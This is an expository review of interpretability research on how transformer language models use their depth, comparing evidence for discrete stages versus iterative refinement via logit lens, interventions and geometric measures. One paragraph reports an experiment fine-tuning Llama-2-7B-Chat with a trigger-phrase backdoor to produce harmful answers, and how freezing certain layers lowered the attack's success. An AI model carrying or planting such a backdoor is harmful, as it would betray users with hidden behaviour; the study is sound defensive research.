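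In the largest model, which has 80 layers, the lens output went through three phases. Up to layer 40, the distribution was almost uniform over the 32,000 tokens in the vocabulary. From layer 41 to 70, it was concentrated on a few tokens, and the English word dominated. From layer 71, the Chinese word dominated instead.

The logit lens shows only what the unembedding matrix picks up, so the researchers also measured how closely the hidden state lines up with the output tokens in general. Each row $w_t$ of the unembedding matrix belongs to one token *t*. For a vocabulary of *v* tokens, the token energy *E* of a state *h* satisfies

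$$E(h)^2=\frac{\frac{1}{v}\sum_{t}\cos^2(h,w_t)}{\frac{1}{v^2}\sum_{s,t}\cos^2(w_s,w_t)}.$$

The numerator is the average squared cosine between the state and the tokens' rows. The denominator is the same average between the rows themselves, so a state that pointed in a typical token's direction would have an energy of about 100%. In the 80-layer model, the energy stayed near 20% until about layer 70, then rose to 30% as the predictions switched from English to Chinese. Since the formula gives the square of *E*, the average squared cosine between the state and the tokens rose from 4% to 9% of the average between the tokens themselves, which means the state was still far less aligned with the tokens than they are with one another.

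A low energy, such as 20%, means that the state points mainly in directions in which the token vectors (the rows of the unembedding matrix) have only small components. It does not mean that only 20% of the state lies in a "token subspace", because the token vectors span all 8,192 dimensions and no part of the state lies outside them. The scale also depends on how unevenly the token vectors are spread across directions. If they were spread evenly, every possible state would score 100%.

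From these measurements, Wendler and colleagues infer that the model first builds features of the input, then represents a concept that is closer to English than to other languages, and finally produces the Chinese word for it. They did not alter any hidden states to test this. The last phase could be new computation, because the model must combine the concept with the target language to get the word. It could also be relocation, if the model had already computed the Chinese word and stored it in directions that the lens misses. The tasks were also simple. When the model only had to repeat a Chinese word, the probability of the Chinese version rose alongside that of the English one instead of after it.

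Later work found the same late rise in readability in other models, but suggests that the first phase already contains some information about the final prediction. Lombardo, Trimigno and Cagnoni (2026), in *A Geometric Perspective on Next-Token Prediction in Large Language Models*, studied eight Qwen2.5 and OLMo 2 models with 1 to 32 billion parameters. On ordinary text, the logit lens's top token matched the model's final prediction about 1% of the time in the early layers, 3–10% in the middle and 30–50% near the end. They also trained a corrected lens for each layer, which first applies a linear map and a shift to bring the state closer to the form that the unembedding matrix takes as input. Its top token matched the final prediction for roughly a fifth to a third of tokens after the first layer, and for about 56% in the middle layers.

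Some information about the next token is therefore available long before the logit lens can detect it. Many words have a likely successor whatever came before them, so a trained lens can score well by learning common word pairs, even if the model hasn't yet processed the context. Still, the trained lens's accuracy rose smoothly through all the layers, so the sudden rise under the logit lens probably comes at least partly from information moving into the directions that the unembedding matrix uses.

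A hidden state may also decode to the token it started from. The residual stream begins with the embedding of the current token but must end with a prediction of the next one. In *Residual Connections and the Causal Shift*, Lys, Gripon and colleagues (2026) looked for the depth at which this shift happens. Gemma-2-2B uses the same matrix for embedding and unembedding, so the logit lens can detect either token. They ran 1,000 Wikipedia passages through the model and counted how often each token was among the lens's top five. They also measured how far the state had moved along the line from the current token's vector to the next token's vector.

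In both tests, the shift occurred at around layer 17 of 26. Llama-3.2-3B and Mistral-7B showed a similar shift at other depths. The researchers measured alignment with two tokens, and in the layers between, many states decoded to nothing recognizable. They say that the shift does not occur at a sharply defined layer and that different tokens may shift at different depths. In one of their examples, from an article on the Fourier transform, the state for "musical" still decoded to "musical" at layer 20, while the state for "into" had stopped decoding to "into" by layer 7.

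Lys and colleagues then tried to use the shift to improve training. In small 12-layer models, they weakened the path that carries the old hidden state past a layer, one layer at a time. This helped most at the first layer and second most at the last. When the model could learn where to weaken the path, its accuracy improved by less than one percentage point on each of four datasets. If the old token interfered from a particular depth onwards, we might expect the largest benefit there, so the experiment gives little support to a boundary in the middle of the network.

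### Which layers and tokens the prediction depends on

Information that researchers can read from a hidden state may not affect the model's output, so the argument for stages also needs interventions. In *The Remarkable Robustness of LLMs*, Lad, Gurnee and Tegmark (2024) deleted one layer at a time from four GPT-2 and four Pythia models by letting the hidden state skip it. They also swapped each pair of neighbouring layers. They then compared the altered models' predictions with the original models' on text from the Pile, a large public training corpus.

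Deleting the first layer, or swapping it with the second, ruined the predictions. Swapping the last two layers did similar damage in the Pythia models, but the GPT-2 models largely kept their predictions. The middle layers were far less sensitive, and swapping two of them did less harm than deleting one. Overall, the altered models kept 72–95% of the original prediction accuracy without retraining.

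Lad and colleagues combined these results with other measurements, some of them on three Phi models as well, and proposed four stages:

| Stage | Proposed job | Main evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Detokenization | Joining pieces of words and names | Deleting the first layer ruins predictions, and early attention heads attend more to the previous five tokens |
| Feature engineering | Building features from the context | The logit lens barely approaches the final prediction, while earlier probing and editing studies found features forming here |
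| Prediction ensembling | Turning features into candidates for the next token | Neurons that promote particular tokens appear around the midpoint and peak at about 85% of depth |
| Residual sharpening | Removing leftover features and adjusting confidence | Neurons that suppress particular tokens outnumber those that promote them, and MLP outputs are at their largest |

To find the promoting and suppressing neurons, they multiplied each neuron's output weights by the unembedding matrix, which gives the neuron's direct effect on every token's score. A promoting neuron strongly raises the scores of a few tokens and hardly affects the rest, while a suppressing neuron strongly lowers the scores of a few. As promoting neurons became more common, the logit lens's predictions quickly approached the final ones.

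The researchers also tested whether such neurons work together. They trained probes on the activity of 32 neurons to predict whether the next token would be "ing". Probes that used several neurons did better than those that used one, and sometimes better than the model's own prediction. This fits their idea that many neurons each contribute to the prediction of the next token, although adding informative inputs would usually improve a probe anyway.

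Deleting and swapping layers distinguishes the first layer, and in Pythia the last, from the rest, but doesn't reveal a boundary in the middle. The evidence for the proposed change of function at the midpoint comes from the logit lens and the neuron counts. If one middle layer began an essential new task, deleting it should do much more damage than deleting its neighbours. A new stage could still begin gradually, with many layers each contributing a small part, and Lad and colleagues describe the boundaries as "fuzzy". They add that stages can overlap and that averaging over many tokens may hide what happens to particular kinds of token.

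The damage from deleting a layer is also hard to interpret. In the Pythia models, attention and the MLP run in parallel, so the first MLP receives information only about the current token. Lad and colleagues therefore treat the first layer as an extension of the embedding. Later layers may fail without it because their input is unlike anything they received in training, regardless of what the first layer computes.

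In *Depth-Wise Emergence of Prediction-Centric Geometry in Large Language Models*, Haim and McNamee (2026) made more targeted changes. They gave each of three models 144 prompts such as "Let's do some calendar math. Four months from May is", for which the correct answer is September. Llama 3.1 8B answered correctly 95% of the time, Mistral 7B 85% and Qwen2.5 7B 70%.

The first kind of intervention changed the input month. To turn "May" into "March" at layer ℓ, they averaged the hidden states of the month token over all prompts with each month and added the difference to the state for "May":

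$$h_\ell \leftarrow h_\ell + \big(\text{average state for March}-\text{average state for May}\big).$$

If the edit works, the model should favour July over September. The second kind of intervention changed the prediction. The researchers grouped the prompts by the month the model predicted, averaged the last token's hidden states in each group, and added the difference between two groups' averages to the last token's hidden state. For both kinds of intervention, they measured how much the gap between the new and old answers' scores changed.

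Editing the starting month worked mainly in the first two thirds of the layers, and editing the last token worked mainly in the last third. Editing the number of months also worked only early. Haim and McNamee conclude that the models move from processing the context to forming a prediction. They call this transition sharp but give only these approximate fractions of depth.

This is the best evidence so far for a change in what the output depends on, but the two interventions act on different tokens. Attention has to carry the month and the number from their own tokens to the last one. After that, editing the earlier tokens can no longer affect the output. Editing the last token before the information arrives should also fail, because its state is nearly the same whichever month the model will predict, so the difference between the averages is close to zero. The crossover may therefore mark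 the depth at which information reaches the last token, and copying it there is not new computation in itself. Adding four months to May is new computation, but the experiment doesn't establish at which token or layer the addition happens.

A further test changed either the direction of a state or its length, but not both. Replacing the last token's direction with the average direction for another prediction still produced that prediction in the last third of the layers. Changing only the length never did. Both results fit the architecture, since the model normalizes the last hidden state before scoring tokens.

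Changing only the direction of the input tokens failed at every layer. This is harder to explain, because the next sublayer receives a token's direction but not its length, so the successful early edits must also have worked by changing direction. The direction-only edit may have failed because it replaced the whole direction instead of adding a difference to it, which removed other information in the token. The failure is therefore weak evidence that directions matter less in early layers.

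### Where the geometry changes

Lombardo and colleagues asked where in the residual stream the information about the next token lies, whereas most of the measures so far concern one hidden state at a time. Their corrected lens turns a state *h* into $h + A_\ell h + b_\ell$, where the matrix $A_\ell$ and the vector $b_\ell$ are specific to layer ℓ. They took the input directions on which $A_\ell$ acts most strongly, mainly the top 5%, 10% or 15%, and called their span the predictive readout subspace. They then compared the subspaces of neighbouring layers by the average cosine of the angles between them. An average of 1 means the subspaces are the same, and 0 means they are perpendicular.

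In all eight models the similarity rose, levelled off and fell. On average the first phase took up 19.8% of the depth, the second 59.0% and the third 21.2%. Several other measures differed between the phases:

- The hidden states spread over more dimensions during the first phase, then stopped expanding.
- Updates were nearly orthogonal to the current state throughout. In seven of the eight models they were most nearly so in the second phase, and in all eight they were least so in the third.
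- The updates grew much longer in the third phase, by up to ten times, and in seven models they concentrated on fewer directions.

The researchers infer that the model first stores several candidates for the next token, then makes one stronger than the others, and finally writes that one in a form the unembedding matrix can decode. Deeper models mostly had a longer second phase, while the third took up about the same number of layers at every depth. Pythia models of different depths also differ mainly in their middle layers.

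The paper acknowledges that these are correlations, and it reports no interventions. Its method for finding boundaries also always produces two, even for a perfectly smooth arch. It splits the similarity profile at the midpoint, draws a straight line between the ends of each half, and picks the layer in each half where the profile is farthest from the line. Changing the size of the subspace moved the boundaries by only one to three layers, so their positions are fairly stable, but this doesn't show that they are sharp. Smooth, single-peaked curves fitted most of the profiles very well, which suggests gradual change.

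The fall in similarity at the end may also have a technical cause. Near the last layer the logit lens needs little correction, so $A_\ell$ should become small. The similarity measure isn't affected by the size of $A_\ell$, and the strongest directions of a very small matrix may depend largely on noise from training the lens. The increase in update length doesn't have this problem, so it is better evidence that something changes in the third phase.

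Haim and McNamee also looked for a geometric change that would match the boundary found by their interventions. On Wikipedia text, they compared the angles between hidden states with the differences between the model's predictions. When the tokens differed, the angles were unrelated to the predictions in early layers, but in the last third, states at small angles to each other tended to give similar predictions. This pattern disappeared when the words were in random order. When every state belonged to the same token, a full stop, the relationship strengthened gradually over the whole depth of the model. The boundary marked on these curves comes from the interventions and was not estimated from the curves, so the two agree only approximately.

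Their measure of dimensionality, the participation ratio, estimates how many directions a set of states effectively uses. If $\lambda_i$ is the variance along direction *i*, the ratio is $(\sum_i\lambda_i)^2/\sum_i\lambda_i^2$, which equals 10 when ten directions have equal variance and the others have none. For the full stops, the ratio rose and fell within the early layers and then stabilized, well before the last third of the layers. Untrained models had a different profile, so training produces this early change, but it doesn't coincide with the shift to forming predictions.

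CKA also shows an early change. *Spectral Insights into Data-Oblivious Critical Layers in Large Language Models* (Liu, Hsiung and colleagues, 2025) averaged the CKA between each layer and its neighbours on both sides, using the last token of each prompt. A low average means the layer differs strongly from its neighbours. In the 32-layer Llama-2-7B-Chat, the largest changes came between layers 8 and 14, with little change after layer 15. The pattern across layers was similar for all five datasets tested on the same model, but differed between models.

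They then checked whether the same layers change most in fine-tuning, which is further training on a specific task. After fine-tuning a model, they restored the original weights of five neighbouring layers at a time and measured how much the model's error increased. In five models that already had instruction or chat training, restoring layers with low CKA tended to do the most harm. The rank correlations ranged from −0.51 to −0.97, where −1 is a perfect inverse relationship. In the base version of Llama-2-7B, which had no chat training, the correlations were weaker, ranging from −0.31 to +0.15.

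The link is useful for the models where it holds. Liu and colleagues fine-tuned Llama-2-7B-Chat on data meant to make it produce harmful answers when a trigger phrase appears. By one measure, the attack succeeded on 35% of test prompts when all layers could change. Freezing the five layers with the highest CKA reduced this to 17.7%, and freezing the five with the lowest reduced it to 9%. But a layer that fine-tuning changes easily does not necessarily begin a new computation. The correlation is nearly absent in the base model, which suggests that chat training helps create the link, perhaps because the layers it changed are also the ones that change most in later fine-tuning.

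The researchers tested what these layers contribute by removing the strongest directions of variation from the hidden states at layer 12 of the chat model. Removing the top direction mostly changed the format of the answers, and 87% of them kept their meaning. Removing the top three made the model discuss every option in a multiple-choice question. Liu and colleagues infer that the second and third directions help the model condense reasons into a conclusion. In two examples they print in full, however, the model chose the same correct option whichever directions they removed, so the edit changed only how it presented its answer.

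### Whether the changes happen at the same depth

The studies used different models and prompts, so their boundaries are only roughly comparable:

| What changes | Model | Depth |
|---|---|---|
| Similarity between inputs, measured by CKA | Llama-2-7B-Chat | Layers 8–14 of 32 (25–44%) |
| The English version of the answer becomes readable | Llama 2 70B | Layer 41 of 80 (51%) |
| Neurons that promote particular tokens appear | GPT-2, Pythia and Phi | About 50%, with a peak at 85% |
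| States move from the current token to the next | Gemma-2-2B | Around layer 17 of 26 (65%) |
| The last token replaces earlier tokens as the best place to edit | Llama 3.1 8B, Mistral 7B, Qwen2.5 7B | About 67% |
| The predictive readout subspace stabilizes, then turns | Qwen2.5 and OLMo 2 | About 20% and 79% on average |
| Token energy rises and Chinese takes over | Llama 2 70B | Around layer 70 of 80 (88%) |

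Several changes occur near the middle of the network. Csordás and colleagues also found that the cosine between update and hidden state changes sign near the middle of Llama 3.1 70B. Other changes occur in the last third or later. A single boundary would have to stretch over half the network to include them all. Two or more stages fit better, but then a boundary found at almost any depth can seem to confirm one of them.

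Comparisons within one model are more informative. In Llama 2 70B, the English answer became readable at layer 41, but token energy did not rise until about 30 layers later. That later rise fits the argument better, because it happened just as Chinese replaced English as the readable answer. However, readability and token energy are not independent, since both are measured with the unembedding matrix and a state that moves towards the output tokens will tend to affect both.

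Two studies examined the 7-billion-parameter Llama 2 model. Wendler and colleagues found that the probability of the English answer began to rise around the middle of the model's 32 layers, and that the probability of the Chinese answer jumped in the last five. Liu and colleagues found that CKA changed little after layer 15 in the chat version. The largest change in CKA therefore ends about where the answer starts to become readable, and CKA shows no clear change at the switch to the output language. However, the studies used different prompts and differently trained versions of the model, and CKA ignores any shift that all inputs share, so it could miss a general move towards output directions.

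Haim and McNamee come closest to finding several changes at one depth. In three models, the effect of their edits and the meaning of angles both changed in roughly the last third of the layers. But they made the edits on calendar questions and measured the angles on Wikipedia text, and dimensionality changed much earlier.

Abrupt stages could still produce the gradual curves in most of these studies. If each token changed suddenly but at a different layer, the average over many tokens would look smooth. The decoded examples from Gemma make this plausible, since some tokens lost their original identity more than ten layers before others. To test it, researchers would have to find the layers of the turn, the first readable answer and the change in sensitivity for each token, and check whether tokens that turn later also reach the other two later.

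## The case that layers mostly refine and reweight

A token's representation can change abruptly between layers without the model starting a new kind of computation. If every layer improves one running estimate of the next token, a jump might occur where the estimate improves quickly, or where the layers switch from removing unhelpful content to strengthening helpful content. Researchers call this gradual improvement iterative inference, an idea that comes from work on image classifiers.

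### One running estimate

Residual networks, or ResNets, are image classifiers built from blocks that add their output to their input, as transformer layers do. The usual view of deep networks is that each layer computes a more abstract representation than the one before. Greff, Srivastava and Schmidhuber (2016), in *Highway and Residual Networks learn Unrolled Iterative Estimation*, pointed out that this view didn't fit what happened when researchers removed layers. Removing any one layer from a 15-layer network without additive connections made it get about 90% of images wrong on a ten-class task, no better than guessing. Removing a block from a ResNet usually reduced accuracy only slightly, as did many ways of reordering its blocks.

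Greff and colleagues proposed that the blocks in a group all estimate the same features and make the estimate less noisy step by step. If $a_i^k$ is the value of feature *i* after block *k*, and $A_i$ is the value it is converging to, then

$$\mathbb{E}\big[a_i^k-A_i\big]=0.$$

In a 50-layer ResNet, across 5,000 images, the average error was close to zero in three of the four groups of blocks, and the errors spread less widely from block to block within each group. The shrinking spread would be weak evidence of refinement if the errors were measured against the output of the group's last block, because even a random walk gets closer, on average, to its own end point with each step.

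This account allows new levels of representation only between groups of layers, where a ResNet projects its vectors to a different number of dimensions. A transformer's residual stream has the same width throughout, so a transformer would have to learn any such boundaries in training.

Jastrzębski, Arpit and colleagues (2017), in *Residual Connections Encourage Iterative Inference*, derived a more precise version. Let $\mathcal{L}(h)$ be the loss, or prediction error, if the network classified directly from state *h*. For small updates,

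$$\mathcal{L}(h_L)\approx\mathcal{L}(h_{\ell-1})+\sum_{j=\ell}^{L}u_j\cdot\nabla\mathcal{L}(h_{j-1}).$$

Training reduces the final loss, so it encourages each update to point against the gradient $\nabla\mathcal{L}$, the direction in which the loss rises fastest. In four ResNets, the cosine between update and gradient was negative at every block, and in the deeper networks it was most negative in the higher blocks. But in two of the networks, the first few blocks made updates up to twice as long as the state, and removing those blocks ruined the predictions. Jastrzębski and colleagues conclude that early blocks tend to learn new representations and later ones refine them.

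Refining in this sense means lowering the loss, which is not the same as reweighting. In the earlier example, the hidden state (3, 4, 0) has a zero in its third direction, which represents "Paris". If "Paris" is the correct next token, adding a "Paris" component lowers the loss, so the update points against the gradient even though its content is new. Iterative inference is therefore compatible with new computation. The stronger claim that later layers only adjust what is already there needs separate evidence.

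*Eliciting Latent Predictions from Transformers with the Tuned Lens* applies the idea to language models by treating each layer as a small update to a hidden prediction of the next token. In *How Do LLMs Use Their Depth?*, Gupta, Yeung and colleagues (2025) call their version "Guess-then-Refine". They found that the top-ranked predictions in early layers are mostly common tokens, which later layers replace with tokens that fit the context. Here too, "refine" covers more than reweighting. Replacing "the" with "Paris" improves a prediction, but the model may have to compute something new to get "Paris".

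### From erasing to strengthening in Llama 3.1 70B

The most detailed case for refinement in large language models comes from Csordás and colleagues. They asked whether deeper models combine intermediate results in ways that shallower models can't, or spread the same work over more layers. Most of their measurements use Llama 3.1 70B and ten random school math problems from the GSM8K dataset. They chose math because earlier studies had found it unusually sensitive to skipped layers, which would make sense if solving math problems depends on intermediate results.

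Their first evidence is the cosine between the update and the hidden state. They interpret a negative value as erasing features, a positive value as strengthening them, and a value near zero as writing a new one. The cosine was near zero at the first layer, which they attribute to the layer bringing in context from neighbouring tokens. It was then mostly positive for several layers and largely negative for the rest of the first half. Near the middle of the network, it switched sharply from negative to positive, at about the same depth as the drop in relative update size. The other Llama and Qwen models they tested had similar cosine profiles.

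Csordás and colleagues call this abrupt change a phase transition, but they conclude that the layers after it adjust the prediction and do no new kind of computation. The change would be an obvious candidate for a new stage of computation if abrupt changes marked such stages.

### What the sign of the cosine can hide

As Csordás and colleagues warn, erasing or strengthening can hide a new feature, and this weakens the cosine evidence. Take again the state (3, 4, 0), with strengths for "asks for a capital", "France" and "Paris":

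| Layer update | Cosine with the state | Interpretation from the cosine | What the layer did |
|---|---|---|---|
| (0, 0, 1) | 0 | Writes a new feature | Wrote "Paris" |
| (−1.5, −2, 0) | −1 | Erases | Halved both old features |
| (−1.5, −2, 1) | −0.93 | Erases | Halved both old features and wrote "Paris" |
| (1.5, 2, 1) | 0.93 | Strengthens | Strengthened both old features by half and wrote "Paris" |
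| (4, −3, 0) | 0 | Writes a new feature | Reweighted the old features to 7 and 1 |

For the update (−1.5, −2, 1), the dot product with the state is −12.5. The state has length 5 and the update has length 2.69, so the cosine is −12.5/(5 × 2.69) = −0.93. "Paris" is as strong as in the first row, but the cosine makes the layer look as if it only erases. The last row shows the opposite error, a cosine of zero for an update that adds nothing new.

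Their other caveat is superposition. When feature directions overlap, a new feature can have a positive cosine with the state and look like the strengthening of existing features. Deletions can also be hard to recognize, because a hidden state usually contains many features. If a state consisted of 100 equally strong, perpendicular features, an update that completely erased one of them would have a cosine of only −0.1 with the state.

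The sign of the cosine between the update and the state may also describe only a small part of the update. If the cosine is *c*, a share of $1-c^2$ of the update's squared length is orthogonal to the state, so at 0.2 or −0.2 that share is 96%. Lombardo and colleagues found updates nearly orthogonal to the state at all depths in Qwen2.5 and OLMo 2. If Llama's updates are similar, the sign change in the middle layers concerns a small part of each update and doesn't show whether the rest changed too.

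Evidence from individual neurons suggests the reverse order. *Understanding Gated Neurons in Transformers from Their Input-Output Functionality* (2025) compares the direction each MLP neuron reads from the stream with the direction it writes to. Across the models taken together, the median cosine between the two is highest in the early-middle layers and falls below zero later. This suggests that neurons in the early-middle layers tend to strengthen what they detect, while neurons in later layers tend to weaken it. The two findings can both be true, since weights don't show how often a neuron is active, and a layer can weaken some features while lengthening the state as a whole. But it isn't safe to assume that individual features are erased first and strengthened later.

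### Layers that partly undo the previous one

Some of the erasing may remove what the previous layer has just added. Patrawala, Feng and colleagues (2026), in *LLM Layers Immediately Correct Each Other*, measured the cosine between the updates of neighbouring layers on about 100,000 tokens. In five of seven model families, including Llama 3 and Qwen2, it averaged about −0.2, mainly because of layers in the first two thirds of each model. Unrelated vectors in 4,096 dimensions would almost always have a cosine within 0.05 of zero. Updates from layers further apart were mostly orthogonal or pointed in similar directions. GPT-2 and Phi models did not show the pattern.

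The opposition between neighbouring updates isn't a by-product of adding them together. In OLMo 7B it was absent 5% of the way through training, visible at 21%, and stronger after that. Interventions also showed that a layer's correction grows roughly in proportion to the size of the previous layer's update. Patrawala and colleagues suggest that each layer adds candidate features and the next removes those that don't fit. In Llama 3.1 8B, such corrections were more common on tokens whose meaning depends on context. Counting neighbouring updates with a cosine below −0.1 as corrections, a line break had 12.4 on average and the token "sustainability" had 7.6.

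This could account for part of the erasing phase in Llama 3.1 70B, because the hidden state includes the update that the next layer opposes. Suppose the previous update is 30% as long as the state, and the new update has a cosine of −0.2 with it and is perpendicular to the rest of the state. The new update's cosine with the whole state is then −0.06, which could be mistaken for slight erasing of old features even though the layer has only removed part of the previous layer's update.

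This kind of correction supports refinement, but not the idea that features steadily accumulate in the stream. However, an addition that the next layer cancels was still new when it was made. The average may also understate the correction in some directions. At a cosine of −0.2, only 4% of the update's squared length lies along the previous update, but Patrawala and colleagues found one subspace in which the next layer cancels additions one for one, and a smaller one in which it reinforces them.

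### What depends on the second half

Csordás and colleagues did not rely on the cosine alone. They ran each prompt twice, once normally and once skipping a layer *s*, so that the hidden state passed it unchanged. For each later layer ℓ, they measured how much its update changed,

$$\frac{\|u_\ell-\bar u_\ell\|}{\|u_\ell\|},$$

where $\bar u_\ell$ is the update in the run with the skipped layer. They took the largest value over all tokens and prompts, so that a dependence that matters only occasionally would still show up. Skipping a layer in the first half changed later updates considerably, while skipping one in the second half changed them much less. Yet layers in the second half mattered about as much to the output probabilities as those in the first.

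They then skipped a layer only for tokens up to a random position and measured the effect on tokens after that position. Skipping layers in the second half had almost no effect on these later tokens, apart from a few layers at the very top. From about the same depth, the logit lens distribution moved closer to the model's final prediction, and its top five tokens increasingly matched the final top five. Csordás and colleagues infer that the first half gathers information and may build on intermediate results, and that the second half refines the prediction for the current token.

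Taking the maximum makes the low values in the second half more convincing, since no token in the sample showed a strong dependence. But ten problems of one kind are a small sample. Some decline with depth is also unavoidable, because a layer can affect later tokens only through attention in the layers above it, and the last layer has none above it. This unavoidable decline doesn't explain a sharp drop halfway through the model.

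A more serious limitation is that the test on later tokens misses results used only for the next prediction. Suppose layer 60 computes "Paris" at the end of "The capital of France is". If the text continues with "Paris", later tokens can get the answer from that word and don't depend on layer 60. The test would find no reuse, even though layer 60 did new computation to produce the answer. The experiment is therefore good evidence that the second half of the layers rarely produces intermediate results for other tokens, but not that these layers compute nothing new.

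The independence of the later layers also fits poorly with the simplest version of iterative inference, in which each layer corrects the estimate left by the one before. Skipping a layer should then change the corrections that follow, but in the second half of Llama 3.1 70B it changes them only slightly. The outputs of those layers look more like separate terms in a sum than a chain of corrections.

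### What additional layers contribute

In their work on inverse depth scaling, Liu and colleagues propose something close to a sum of separate contributions. They measured how far each layer of the Pythia models turns the hidden state, and compared three ways a model could use its depth. Each layer could compute a new level of abstraction from the previous one, the layers could take small steps along a smooth path, or many layers could each attempt roughly the same transformation, with errors that partly cancel when their updates are added.

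If layers average out one another's errors, extra depth should reduce the loss by a predictable amount. Suppose each of *L* layers makes 1/*L* of the change that the hidden state needs, based on an estimate of the whole change with an independent error of typical size σ. Each layer then adds an error of about σ/*L*, and because these errors are independent, their sum is about σ/√*L*. Near its minimum, the loss grows with the square of the error, so the part of the loss due to limited depth is proportional to σ²/*L* and would halve if the number of layers doubled.

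Liu and colleagues fitted a formula with separate terms for width, depth and training data to about 200 results from the Chinchilla models, a set of language models of varying size and training data. The term for depth $L$ fell in proportion to $1/L^{1.2\pm0.3}$, which is consistent with averaging. They also trained small networks of 6 to 48 layers to imitate a 128-layer network. When the large network's layers all shared the same weights, so that its hidden state followed a smooth path, the exponent reached 3 in fully trained imitators. When each layer had unrelated weights, the exponent stayed near 1 and neighbouring updates were nearly perpendicular, much as in Pythia.

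The exponent alone isn't enough to identify the mechanism, because networks trained to imitate the smooth one also had an exponent near 1 before training was complete. Liu and colleagues say they can't exclude other explanations. But they reject the idea that each additional layer handles a new level of abstraction, because deeper Pythia models make smaller turns in the middle layers instead of adding layers with a distinct role.

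But layers may still form groups with different functions and average their errors within each group. To illustrate this, the researchers gave Pythia-12B the prompt "The Space Needle is in downtown", disturbed the embeddings of "Space Needle", and restored one original hidden state at a time. Restoring states in two separate groups of layers helped the model predict "Seattle". The researchers interpret the earlier group as retrieving stored information about the Space Needle and the later group as extracting the city from it. A jump could therefore mark a change of function between two groups, even if most layers only refine the work of their own group.

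To examine the effect of depth, Csordás and colleagues trained linear maps to predict the hidden states of the 14-billion-parameter version of Qwen 2.5 from those of the 1.5-billion-parameter version, with one map for each pair of layers. The maps worked best between layers at the same relative depth, so a layer halfway through the smaller model best predicted a layer halfway through the larger one. If the larger model used its extra layers for computations that the smaller one lacks, we would expect some of its layers to have no good match. They conclude that the larger model is more likely a "stretched out" version of the smaller one. Training the maps took 80 days of GPU time, so they tested only this pair, and they recommend repeating the experiment with deeper models.

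The result compares different models, not layers of the same model. Two models that both join pieces of words first, recall facts next and form predictions last would also match at equal relative depths, even if every stage involved new computation. The error measure may also miss small additions, because it compares the size of the error with the length of the whole hidden state. An answer that takes up little of that length would hardly affect the score.

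A follow-up by Hu, Zhou and Zhang (2025), *What Affects the Effective Depth of Large Language Models?*, found that effective depth, the number of layers a model uses effectively, grows with model size but remains a stable fraction of the total. It was also largely the same across tasks, and it did not increase significantly in versions of Qwen 2.5 trained on the output of the reasoning model DeepSeek-R1. However, Csordás and colleagues found that among 132 base models on a public leaderboard, deeper models scored higher even after accounting for width. More accurate averaging could produce such gains without any new kind of computation.

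### Whether later layers need less capacity

If later layers mainly strengthen content already present, they may need fewer parameters. Bayat, Behrouz and Courville (2026), in *Tapered Language Models*, tested this by moving MLP neurons between layers while keeping the total parameter count fixed. They divided a 440-million-parameter transformer into early, middle and late thirds. With MLPs of equal width in every layer, its perplexity, a measure of prediction error, was 16.28. Moving neurons from the late layers to the early ones reduced it to 15.96, and moving them from early to late raised it to 17.29. Widening the middle layers instead raised it to 16.61.

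Shrinking the MLPs smoothly, along a cosine curve from 1.5 times the usual width to half of it, did better, lowering perplexity to 14.44. Bayat and colleagues then used this schedule in four architectures at two larger sizes. Average accuracy on common-sense questions rose in all eight comparisons, and perplexity on Wikipedia text improved in seven, though usually by less than half a point.

To explain the gains, they measured "layer-wise novelty" on 2,048 tokens in GPT-2 models with 124 million to 1.5 billion parameters. They calculated the cosine between the hidden state entering a layer and either the whole layer update or the MLP's output alone. They interpret a cosine near zero as new content and a positive one as reinforcement. With the first and last layers excluded, both cosines dropped to low values in the early-middle layers and rose through the second half. The correlation with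 layer number was 0.49 to 0.71 for the MLP output and 0.27 to 0.71 for the whole update.

The measurement adds another model family in which later updates align more with the existing state, but the same problems with cosine similarity apply. It also comes from ordinary GPT-2 models, not the models whose layers Bayat and colleagues resized, so it doesn't establish that low novelty explains why the resizing worked. Early layers may instead benefit from extra neurons because every later layer uses their output.

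The size of the improvement also needs checking. A straight-line decrease with the same widths at both ends gave a perplexity of 15.96, about 1.5 points worse than the cosine curve, even though the two schedules never differ by more than about 11% of the usual width at any layer. Such a large effect from so small a change suggests that some of the difference may come from variation between training runs. The results at larger sizes are more reliable evidence that later layers can do with less capacity, but those layers could still be doing new computation.

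### Whether harder problems use more layers

A problem with several steps offers a more direct test. Attention and the MLP can use a result only after an earlier sublayer has produced it, so if a model works through the steps in order, longer problems should take more layers. Csordás and colleagues looked for this with a depth score,

$$d=\frac{\sum_\ell \ell\,e_\ell}{\sum_\ell e_\ell},$$

where $e_\ell$ is the effect of skipping layer ℓ on later tokens. The score rises when deeper layers matter more. They used 20 examples for each difficulty level of MATH, a set of mathematics problems, and 20 for each number of hops in MQuAKE, a set of questions that require combining several facts. A hop is one step in such a chain. The score rose with neither difficulty nor the number of hops.

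In another test, they replaced one token's hidden state with an uninformative average and checked whether the answer changed. In an arithmetic example, all the tokens, including those needed only for later steps, affected the answer until about the middle of the model. They take this as evidence that the model processes the whole problem with a fixed circuit instead of solving it step by step, but acknowledge that they don't know how such a circuit would solve it. A depth score averaged over layers and tokens could also miss a short chain of steps within the first half of the model.

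Some of their own results count against this view. In Qwen 3 32B, the early layers seem to work independently, and later layers start combining information from earlier tokens at around layer 40. All the earlier computations then appear to matter, which is hard to reconcile with the idea that the second half only refines. Small transformers they trained from scratch on arithmetic also used more layers for later steps. This suggests that transformers can learn to use depth for composition, even if training on general text seldom leads them to do so.

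In *Do Transformers Use Their Depth Adaptively?*, Curth, Lawrence and colleagues (2026) used a more controlled task. Each prompt was a short family story followed by an unfinished sentence whose answer was a single token. For example, "Michael has a son called John. John has a sister named Elizabeth" was followed by an unfinished sentence about how Elizabeth is related to Michael. Each additional relation added a hop, and they generated 100 test stories for each length from two to ten hops. They tested five families of pretrained models with up to 14 billion parameters.

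In several of the larger models, including Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen2.5 7B, the logit lens began to show correct answers about short stories several layers before correct answers about long ones. The smaller models showed little difference, and most did poorly on the task. The larger models may need additional layers to combine more relations, as the composition account predicts. Alternatively, easier answers may produce a stronger signal, which the lens can detect sooner.

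To trace how information moves between tokens, Curth and colleagues changed one relation in a story, for example from "brother" to "uncle". They then restored the original hidden state of one token at one layer and checked whether the original prediction returned, using up to 30 stories for each setting. In longer stories, restoring the changed word stopped working at an earlier layer, because its information had already spread to other tokens. This held for most of the pretrained models, so the depth at which they combine information varies with the problem. In stories with only brothers and sisters, the information also reached the last token at an earlier layer when the story was longer, but not in stories with more varied relations.

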